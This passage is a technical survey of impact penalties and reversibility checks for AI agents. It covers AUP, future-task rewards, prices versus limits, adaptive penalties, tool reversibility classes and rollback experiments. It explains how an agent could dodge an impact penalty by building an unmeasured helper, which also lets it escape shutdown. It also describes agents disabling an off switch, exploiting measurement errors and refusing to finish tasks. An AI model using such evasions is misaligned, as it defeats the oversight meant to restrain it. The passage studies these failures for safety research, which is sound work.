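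| Agent | Cliff Walking: average reward | Falls per episode | Taxi: average reward | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Irreversibility charge only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Charge and rollback | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The charge made results worse in both exercises, with or without rollback. One likely reason is that Φ counts the wrong things here. An agent that steps off the cliff from the starting square lands back on that square at once, so Φ treats the fall as reversible. An agent that walks steadily towards the goal never returns to the squares it has left, so it is charged for making progress.

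Rollback produced the entire improvement, but it assumes that mistakes can be undone. The reported averages add up only if a reversed move subtracts nothing from the score, not even the penalty for falling off the cliff. In Taxi, the full program rolled back 111.5 moves per episode, almost the same as the number of illegal actions the ordinary program made. The agent seems to have kept making mistakes at the same rate while the simulator undid them. Rollback would be useful for an agent editing a document with a saved copy, but it cannot undo a real fall from a cliff.

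### Helpers that escape the measure

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that when a penalty covers only an agent's own abilities, the agent can build a helper whose abilities don't count. His simplest example comes from an earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot earns its reward when it reaches a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor hold teleporters, and a robot that enters one can then go anywhere. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary goal, a red button that only a teleporting robot could reach. The robot is penalized for moving closer to a teleporter, which makes the red button easier to reach, and for moving away, which makes it harder. It therefore zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

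Suppose there are spare parts lying beside the robot. It assembles a helper, programs it to wait for two turns, and then switches it on. Throughout this work, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter rather than rely on the helper. Its attainable utility never changes, so it receives no penalty. From then on the robot does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. The helper goes to the teleporter, becomes as powerful as the designer feared, and brings the robot to the blue button.

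The penalty fails because it measures what the robot could achieve if it turned to the auxiliary goal, but treats the helper's program as fixed. The robot can exploit this by programming the helper to keep the robot's prospects constant if the robot ever pursues the auxiliary goal, and to act freely otherwise. The robot doesn't strictly need a helper. Armstrong points out that a robot that can lock its own steering can roll straight past a button it isn't supposed to be able to press, because it has made itself unable to turn.

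Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade with a helper than penalties for gaining them. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, so it is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by making the helper obey orders, but then it really has kept its options. Armstrong therefore thinks that helpers undermine AUP much more than they undermine relative reachability. Penalizing only losses still works when the agent has a helper, but it doesn't deter the agent from escaping shutdown. Penalizing gains as well would deter the escape, except that the agent can use a helper to avoid that penalty.

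Under the earlier post, a commenter who wrote a series on impact measures accepted the point and called it probably the main open problem in the field. Under the later post, the same commenter was more optimistic, arguing that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that nobody needs to work out who is responsible for a helper's actions. The SafeLife results support the first claim, but they aren't evidence about the loophole, because no agent in SafeLife could build and program another agent.

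Another commenter considered penalizing any rise in how well the auxiliary goal can be achieved, without comparing it with inaction. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at that goal, since the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers. Armstrong finds that the loophole narrows if the designer uses the same inaction policy for the baseline and for looking ahead. The helper can then still acquire the power to bring about the auxiliary outcome, but it must not actually do so.

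Naiff and Goel add that persuading a person to do the work would serve the agent as well as building a machine. They note that one older proposal avoids this problem by comparing billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with what they would have been without the agent, regardless of who changed them. But somebody has to choose the facts. Naiff and Goel also doubt that penalizing only losses would restrain an agent that has grown powerful by some other means, because such an agent can do great damage without losing the ability to reach its goals. A robot with a factory that can make any vase on request could smash every vase in its owner's house and incur almost no penalty.

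## Setting the price, and knowing when a price is not enough

A designer who penalizes an agent for losing options must choose the size of the penalty as well as its formula. As before, λ is the workshop robot's penalty for ruling out all four future jobs, and the robot switches from the fast cut to the careful one when λ passes 4. A designer who doesn't know whether λ should be above or below 4 can try different values and watch the agent, or calculate λ from the jobs that are likely to come in. The designer can also replace the penalty with a fixed limit, or let the penalty change as losses occur.

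### Trying different prices

Turner and colleagues varied λ in the small grids where they tested attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent pushed the crate into the corner when λ was low, and never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode, and the agent is penalized by exactly λ because it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent does better by standing still.

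The ceiling is 1 only because the task reward is 1. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a task with a reward of 50 would have a ceiling of 50. A value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the reward. They describe λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be.

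They tentatively suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. This is safer than raising it from zero, because an agent does nothing if λ is too high, but may already have done something irreversible if λ is too low. The designer also only has to check whether the agent is useful, which is much easier than noticing everything it has damaged.

The advice fails if the only way to do the task is harmful. In the grid with the off switch, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished. A designer who lowered the price until the agent finished would end up with an agent that disables the switch. An agent that looks far enough ahead does this once the price falls to about 0.5, because it incurs two penalties of about λ each for a reward of 1.

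*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) tuned its price in a similar way, trying eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and keeping the highest one at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task. That works well in grids where a harmless detour earns as much as the shortest path. In the workshop, only the fast cut earns the full 10 units, so the same procedure would set the price just below 4 and the robot would cut through the centre of the sheet. Accepting 90% of the full reward, as the paper did for some agents, would not change this. This kind of tuning finds options that the agent can keep with almost no loss of reward, but it can't determine how much progress an option is worth.

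### Calculating the price from future needs

A designer who knows something about future jobs can calculate the price. Suppose a new job worth 8 comes in with probability p before the workshop gets another sheet, and is equally likely to be any of the four. A robot that has ruled out all four jobs has an expected loss of 8p, so the price λ is 8p. The careful cut is best once p exceeds one half.

The probability has to cover the whole period in which the option could matter. A 5% chance of a new job each week comes to 51% over 14 weeks, which is enough to justify the careful cut if the workshop can wait that long without discounting.

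The difference in expected value between the fast and careful cuts is 6 times the distance of p from one half. A designer who thinks p is 0.4 when it is really 0.6 will choose the wrong cut, but the workshop will lose only 0.6 units on average. If p is really 0.9, the average loss is 2.4. So although the robot's behaviour changes abruptly at λ = 4, a small error in p near that point loses the workshop little, provided the jobs are worth what the designer thinks.

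Krakovna and colleagues turn this idea into a general formula. They treat the agent's current task as the first of two, where the second is still unknown, and add a reward for being able to do the second:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i. V\*_i(s) is 1 if the agent is already in state i, and decreases with each step the agent would need to get there. The weight β is the importance of the next task relative to the current one. In the workshop, β is 8p, each F(i) is one quarter, and each V\*_i is 1 or 0, so the formula gives 8p times the share of jobs kept.

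D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step, as if the task could end at any step with that probability. An agent that stayed in one state forever would collect (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the value of its options, the same as if it finished there. It therefore can't build up unlimited reward by staying in a state with many options.

Finishing a task doesn't bring an automatic penalty either, because the next task starts from wherever the current one ends. This removes the reason AUP agents refuse to finish when λ is above 1. A high enough β can still stop an agent from doing tasks that use something up. For example, if half of the possible future tasks need a coin to stay where it is, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for collecting the coin will leave it alone once β exceeds 2.

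The formula defines what β should represent, but Krakovna and colleagues had no forecast of future tasks to put into it. They treated every state as equally likely to be the next goal and tuned β as described above. Deriving β from the formula requires a forecast, and there may be little to base one on for a new kind of agent.

### Options that would have disappeared anyway

An extra reward for keeping future tasks possible can make an agent interfere with other people, as when an agent took a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues give a precise test for this. They remove the reward for the current task and ask whether the agent could collect more of the extra reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing. If it could, the extra reward creates an incentive to interfere.

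In the paper's simplest example, the world changes permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent gains by preventing the change unless future tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the old one. Preventing the change loses the agent very little because it can always allow the change later if a task requires it.

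Their solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy since the beginning. Both agents then set out towards the same future goal, and the real agent earns credit only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs N′, the credit is

$$V_i^*(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N,\,N')}\big]$$

If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gets no credit for such a task, whether or not it takes the dish. The real agent also gets no extra credit for being quicker than the imaginary one. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the imaginary agent needs 10, the credit is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

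Krakovna and colleagues tested this with ordinary learning agents in grids containing a vase, a box, or several boxes and coins. The table gives the average number of mistakes per episode. The methods in the last two rows use a neural network to estimate the value of future tasks. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest grid.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
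|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Estimated, no default policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Estimated, with default policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The default policy almost eliminated interference without making other mistakes more common, but estimating the reward brought much of the interference back. In the grid with three boxes, the agent still interfered about a third as often as an agent with no extra reward.

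Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method removes the incentive to interfere when each action has only one possible result. A simple case suggests why it might fail when results depend on chance. Suppose the customer eats the sushi half the time, and the formula draws that outcome separately for each of the two agents. If the real agent does nothing, the sushi survives in both worlds a quarter of the time. If the real agent takes the sushi, it survives in both worlds half the time, so the agent earns more credit for tasks that need it.

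### Setting a limit instead

The instruction "keep at least half the tasks" leads the workshop robot to the middle cut, which no value of λ does.

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes covers instructions of this kind. Usually, the agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity within a limit. Such a limit would let the robot choose at random between the fast and careful cuts, so the designer has to apply the limit to every outcome to get the middle cut. Turner and colleagues object that designers can't be expected to list every constraint that matters. That is a good objection to a list of forbidden harms, but a limit on lost tasks uses the same measure as a price does and needs no such list.

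Economists have compared prices with limits in other settings, especially pollution. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator should charge for an activity or order a particular amount of it. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result, because there is a price at which a profit-seeking firm will choose the amount the regulator wants. Weitzman mentions in a footnote that this requires convexity, and that without it there may be no price that leads the firm to choose certain amounts, as happens with the middle cut.

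The methods differ when the firm knows something the regulator doesn't. In an invented example, a robot digger lays a pipe across a marsh and can leave some of it undisturbed. On soft ground, leaving the first hectare reduces progress by 1 unit, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. On hard ground, each hectare reduces progress by 4 units more than it would on soft ground. The two kinds of ground are equally likely, and the robot finds out which it is only on site, after the designer has given it instructions.

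If each hectare is worth 7.5, the designer should use a price. The robot then leaves 7 hectares on soft ground and 3 on hard ground, for an average gain of 14.5. The best fixed limit, 5 hectares, gives only 12.5 because the robot can't use what it has learned about the ground. Suppose instead that rare birds will nest in the marsh only if at least 5 hectares remain, and that the birds are worth 40. A limit of 5 hectares is then worth 15 on average. With a price of 7.5, the robot leaves too little on hard ground and more than the birds need on soft ground, for an average loss of 3. A price high enough to save the birds on hard ground makes the robot leave 9 hectares on soft ground, which reduces the average gain to zero.

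Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, gives the general rule that a price is better if the benefit of one more unit changes more slowly than its cost, and a fixed quantity is better if the benefit changes faster. His 1974 paper gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, but offering a price would leave the number of flights uncertain, and too few would be a disaster.

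This suggests putting a price on an agent's closing of options while many similar ones remain, and a limit on it when few do. The hundredth usable sheet of aluminium is worth about as much as the ninety-ninth, but the last remaining backup of an archive is worth far more than the second-to-last.

A designer can also combine a price with a limit. Weitzman notes that a price combined with a minimum and maximum quantity should do better than either alone, because a pure price and a pure quantity are both special cases of the combination. If the workshop robot has to keep at least two jobs possible and also faces a price of λ, it makes the middle cut when λ is below 2 and the careful cut when λ is above 2. The price gives the robot a reason to keep more than the minimum, which a limit alone doesn't.

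Weitzman argues that, in principle, choosing a limit requires exactly the same information as choosing a price. But a limit can be easier to enforce. He gives the example of an open-pit mine, where measuring how much pollutant seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but checking whether the mine has installed a certain technology is fairly easy. Similarly, a designer may be unable to measure how many options an agent has destroyed but can easily check whether a backup exists.

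### Adjusting the price from experience

Weitzman's comparison assumes that whoever sets a price has to live with it for a while. If planners could revise it continually and firms responded at once, the difference between prices and limits would hardly matter. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a simple rule for making such revisions. After each step t, the designer observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, which records how badly things went, and changes the price:

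$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the price moves. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly write the rule with the opposite sign, because their λ usually measures boldness instead of caution.) With η = 0.2 and α = 0.05, a loss of 1 raises the price by 0.19, and a step without a loss lowers it by 0.01. Nineteen steps without a loss therefore cancel one loss, so the price ends where it started if one step in twenty, or 5%, has a loss.

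The rule guarantees a low average loss without any assumptions about how likely losses are. The proof takes four steps.

1. Over T steps, the price rises by η times the total loss minus η times αT.
2. Rearranging this gives an average loss of α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).
3. Suppose there is a price, λ_safe, at or above which the agent always acts without loss. The price can then never climb more than η above λ_safe, because it falls whenever it is that high.
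4. The average loss is therefore at most α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1)/T.

If the price starts at 0 and λ_safe is 2, the agent can have at most 11 more losses than the target allows, however long it runs. Its average loss rate is guaranteed to be at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. A larger η allows fewer extra losses but makes the price fluctuate more.

Lekeufack and colleagues require slightly less than step 3 does. A robot may need a few steps to get out of someone's way, so they ask only that enough caution brings the average loss down to the target within K steps. The 1 in the last formula then becomes K.

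The rule did well in their simulated factory, where a robot picks items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps. The rule adjusted the speed and kept failures below the 5% target, and it performed about as well as a method that was given the best speed for that target in advance. Failed grasps are common and do little harm, so the robot could learn from them quickly.

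They also used a recording of real pedestrians to simulate a robot crossing a busy plaza. The price was the weight the robot put on keeping its distance from people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

| Robot's planner | Time to cross | Average distance from nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at zero | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | yes |
| Slowest adjustment | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | yes |
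| Fastest adjustment | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | no |
| High fixed price | never arrived | 6.3 m | no |

The robot with the slowest adjustment easily met its target and still hit someone. Faster adjustment avoided collisions in this recording, but the designer then has to tune η instead of λ. The test also used a single scene, with the same starting point and goal each time.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this rule with a penalty modelled on AUP. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several judges, which can be smaller language models. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

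$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where U is the agent's own score for an action, q_i is a judge's score, and a₀ is a cautious default action. Their guarantee is the one derived above. It requires that the default action never cause a loss, and that every other action get a different score from the default from at least one judge. If both conditions hold, a high enough price always makes the agent choose the default.

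The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or harming others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, played while five copies of a smaller model judged its options. A loss meant choosing an action with more ethical violations than the least harmful one available. The table gives averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

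| Setting | Avoidable violations | Highest price reached | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No price | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than with no price and earned about as much reward. Stricter targets reduced its reward. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the 5% target to take full effect, which fits the formula. But the same model that played also counted the violations, in separate calls, so any it failed to recognise would not have raised the price. The experiment supports the rule for adjusting a price, but it does not test a measure of retained options, because the judges scored ethics.

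### What a price needs

If the measure of options is right, any positive λ keeps a perfect planner on the frontier, because a policy that dominated its choice would have a higher total. A wrong λ then puts the agent at the wrong point on the frontier but wastes nothing. A faulty measure or a badly timed penalty can lead it off the frontier. For example, an agent that rescues a vase from a belt and then puts it back to cancel a recurring penalty breaks the vase and gains nothing for its owner.

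The hardest requirement to meet is that the measure must track what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that measures its impact by how far physical objects move. If it has slightly shifted the Earth's balance, the planets' orbits will change over a billion years, and the planets are so massive that killing everyone would be trivial by comparison on this measure. Few designers would choose that measure, but more sensible measures also have errors, and an agent searching for the best total will tend to find them.

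Suppose 1% of the routes open to a robot close three future jobs, but the measure records no loss and so adds no penalty. A robot that picks a route at random will take one of these routes 1% of the time. If it compares 10 routes, there is about a 10% chance that at least one wrongly has no penalty, and if it compares 1,000, this is nearly certain. Such a route looks better than an equally fast one with an accurate penalty, so the robot will tend to choose it, even without any wish to deceive its designer. Turner and colleagues mention a program that exploited errors in a learned estimate of its reward by hitting a ball back and forth indefinitely in the video game Pong.

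A higher price doesn't solve this problem, because it makes routes with accurately measured losses less attractive but leaves routes with no measured loss as they were. Adjusting the price λ from experience doesn't help either if the measured loss is exactly zero, because the penalty is then zero at any λ. If a harmful action gains the agent 2 units and the measure registers a loss of only 0.01, the price has to reach 200 before the agent stops. If the price rises by 0.19 with each loss, that takes more than 1,000 losses in a row.

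The agent should also receive the penalty only once, for the action that closes the option. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which a single penalty isn't enough. An agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise comparison used by AUP, even when it looks ahead, penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. The agent receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the comparison treats the broken vase as something that would happen anyway, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

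Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which does give it a reason. But that comparison can also make an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues note that relative reachability avoids this if it ignores how long it takes to reach each state. An agent that keeps the vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options and receives no penalty. However, this version also ignores delays, however long they are.

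Some points on the frontier, such as the middle cut, cannot be reached with any price, even when the measure is accurate and the charge is well timed. A designer who wants one of those points needs a limit.

The price has to reflect future needs, and rare needs are hard to learn from experience. A job worth 800 with a 1% chance of arriving justifies the same λ as a certain job worth 8. But there is a 37% chance that no such job will appear while the robot cuts its next 100 sheets. If the designer counts only missed jobs as losses, the adjustment rule will lower the price throughout that time, and the price may be close to zero when the valuable job arrives. Even a rough forecast would be a better basis for setting the price than the workshop's recent history.

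A price can work well for losses that are frequent, modest and easy to measure. The designer can correct the price as evidence comes in, and the agent can use what it learns on site. A price is much less reliable for losses that are rare or barely reflected in the measure.

### Losses that happen only once

Suppose an agent manages a company's files, and the designer uses the adjustment rule with a target of 5%. At step 500, the agent destroys the only copy of the company's archive. It does no further harm, so after 1,000 steps its average loss is 0.1%, far below the target. The rule raises the price by 0.19 once the archive is gone and lowers it again over the next nineteen steps. The guarantee holds throughout but is of no use to the company.

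The rule also depends on losses to find the right price. After a long safe period, the price falls until the agent does something harmful. This is sensible on a conveyor belt, where a few failed grasps show that the belt is running too fast, but it is a dangerous way to learn how much an archive is worth. A designer can set a minimum price without weakening the guarantee, because the minimum can only make the agent more cautious. But the designer then has to base that minimum on a forecast or a judgement about what the archive is worth.

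Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, so they recommend monitoring individual actions as well. Another difficulty is that no loss can count as more than 1. If losing the archive counts as 1, an ordinary mistake should count as a tiny fraction of that, and will hardly change the price.

An agent with a single, very high price λ for every loss would refuse even ordinary work that uses up some minor option, as the AUP agent refuses to finish when λ is above 1. Separate prices for separate losses would avoid this. But even a very high price allows an action if the expected gain is large enough, so an agent that overestimates the gain, or underestimates the risk, may still act.

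A limit on total risk is better suited to a loss that can happen only once. The expected number of such losses equals the probability that the loss ever occurs, so a constrained decision process can cap that probability directly. The cap has to cover the whole period of use, because an agent that accepts a one-in-a-million risk with each action has a 9.5% chance of disaster over 100,000 actions. A cap of zero would rarely be workable, because almost any action carries some risk. Enforcing a cap also requires realistic probabilities, and the adjustment rule was attractive partly because it needed none.

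Lekeufack and colleagues describe another version of their method that learns from losses before the agent is in use. The designer tries different levels of caution on n past or simulated cases and picks the boldest level whose average loss is at most

$$\varepsilon-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}$$

The expected loss in the next case is then at most ε, as long as more caution never increases the loss and the next case comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. If ε is one in a thousand, the designer needs at least 999 cases, even if none of them contains a loss. A simulator can supply that many without destroying anything, but the simulated cases have to match the real ones in whatever makes an action irreversible. An agent that has practised on 999 archives with backups will have learned the wrong price for an archive without a backup.

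## Checking whether a software agent's action can be undone

Checking whether an action can be undone is easier for software agents than for most other agents. They change files, databases and accounts through tools, which are named commands with documented effects, so people can review the tools in advance and judge how reversible each one is.

Waghmare and Sufi checked whether actions can be undone for 536 tools. They sorted the actions into five classes and suggested how freely an agent should act in each. The examples in the table are tools whose effects they tested.

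| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Committing a change in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
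| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes that Git has ready to commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No available step is enough | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act alone |

Creating a table is in R2 instead of R1 because dropping the new table can leave an empty internal table behind. The database program SQLite creates this internal table to keep count if the new table numbers its rows automatically. Overwriting rows is in R4 because the tool saves the change to the database before the agent can cancel it. But an agent that copied the old values beforehand can write them back, so the class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool.

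An action belongs in R1 only if it meets the three requirements from the first section: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no effect on outsiders. A log that lists the old values meets only the first requirement. Waghmare and Sufi classify sending a message to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete it later.

Their program gives each action the class of its most severe effect, and treats any tool it doesn't recognize as R4. It assigns a lower class only when a written rule covers the command's specific form. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call functions that change data, so the program can't classify it by its first word alone. A company can move some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the program can't confirm that the copy exists, the action keeps its original class.

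### How reliable the classes are

Waghmare and Sufi put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, more than half are in R4. These percentages don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions, because agents use some tools far more than others.

The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, left two unrated and agreed with the draft on 75 of the other 148. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft did and six as easier. The review was not blind, and an AI system proposed the ratings for 139 tools, which Sufi approved in batches. The review is therefore weak evidence of whether independent reviewers would agree.

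Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 draft labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Only one of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1 kept it. Overall agreement was 51%, which is probably too low because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2. Weighting each class by its share of the full list raises the figure to about 74%. But the middle classes are still the least settled part of the scheme, and they are the reason for having five classes instead of just dividing actions into harmless and irreversible.

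Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change. Editing a shared document can send a notice to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notices, while a reviewer who counts them will put the edit in a higher class.

Many tools also carry labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results matched the draft labels for 363. The makers' labels can't express compensation. For 61 tools, the two sets of labels differ on whether the agent should ask for permission.

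### What asking for permission costs

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often an agent following their rules would interrupt people. They used records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, doing customer service and office tasks, and counted the actions for which it would have had to ask. In 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have produced 1,904 requests. A much simpler rule, requiring the agent to ask before any action that writes something, would have produced 1,895. Both come to about 1.57 requests per run, and the two counts matched in 1,196 of the runs.

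The five classes therefore did not reduce the number of interruptions. About 85% of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have been interrupted at least once. In a separate set of 29 runs where the agent took a harmful action, using the classes would have stopped all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, though the whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible disclosures.

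Saving the earlier state removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because very few of the recorded actions were private file edits that a backup could fully reverse. Backups may still make mistakes much less harmful. The counts also don't include how people would have answered the requests, and a refusal could have changed everything the agent did afterwards.

### When undoing erases a colleague's work

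Even an action with a reliable undo command can become hard to reverse once someone else has built on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent edited and a colleague sometimes edited afterwards. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge |
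|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. If later edits overlap with the agent's, the merge leaves the decision to a person.

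The same problem is harder to notice in a database. In one test, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Dropping the table restored the database's exact starting state but also deleted the colleague's row. A check that only compared the final state with the starting state would have passed. In Git, the colleague's commit came after the agent's, so a command that cancels the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

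A recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that the later work survives. In these experiments the edits happened one after another, so the results don't cover a colleague who is typing while the agent restores the file.

Recovery can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. When an agent closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi tested Safari by a different procedure, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference.

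### Rolling back when the instructions change

An agent may need to undo correct actions too, if the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. For example, an agent might have already emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. *Revisable by Design* argues that the difficulty of adapting depends on what the agent has already done. Compensating for an email or a booking always takes some effort or money, and a settled payment may make it impossible to satisfy the new instructions. Once the agent has acted, better planning can't make adapting easier, but better tools can, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations.

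The paper measures a task's reversibility by ρ, the share of available tools whose actions either change nothing or have an exact inverse. It claims that at least (1 − ρ)n of an agent's n actions should be expected to have unavoidable costs. That would follow only if the agent used all its tools about equally often. For example, an agent with four tools, one of which makes payments, may make only one payment in a hundred steps.

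When the instructions change, the agent follows a rule called earliest-conflict rollback.

1. It searches its record for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions.
2. It keeps everything before that action.
3. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, as far as possible.
4. It makes a new plan from that point.

The rule picks the latest point that removes the conflict, since rolling back further would discard more work and require more compensation. But returning to a single point also reverses later actions that still fit the new instructions. Suppose the agent booked a hotel after sending the wrong proposal, and the guests still need the hotel. Under the rule, the agent cancels the booking, pays the fee and books again. Correcting only the proposal would avoid the fee and the rebooking.

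The paper tested the rule with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, on three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. A separate copy of the model graded the results from 1 to 5. Each row of the table averages 144 runs. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
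| Started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continued under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rollback produced about the same quality as starting again and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The advantage was this large mainly because the change in the test always came immediately after the first action that was hard to undo, and contradicted that action, so there was rarely more than one step to reverse. When changes arrived at the very end of simulations that used a scripted substitute for the language model, rollback discarded 2.1 steps and starting again discarded 7.7.

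Rollback preserved work but used more tokens than starting again. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rollback scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user (2.08), while starting again scored 2.48. Undoing the right action doesn't help much if the agent then plans badly. All the tools were simulated, so the tests didn't cover whether a real recipient could make sense of a corrected email.

### Searching for a way back before acting

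*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse each change before an agent makes it. The program relies on handwritten rules about each tool and on the current state of the database. Each step in the sequence receives a score between 0 and 1.

| Type of step | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w, the rule-writer's confidence in the rule |
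| Reversal that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation that loses a share ℓ of the value, such as a fee | w(1 − ℓ) |
| No way back, because the action uses something up or affects outsiders | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With w = 0.95, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. Ten steps that each lose 10% also pass, because only the lowest score counts. The program never tries out the sequence, so a high score shows only that the rules contain a way to undo the action, and the rules could be wrong.

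The check requires no extra calls to a language model, whereas a rival method that Kang and colleagues tested normally makes two for every proposed change. The main burden is writing rules for each new set of tools, and they did not measure how much work that takes.

The check was tested on six language models that handled simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and business. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 with the two stronger ones. For the shop, it fell with five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

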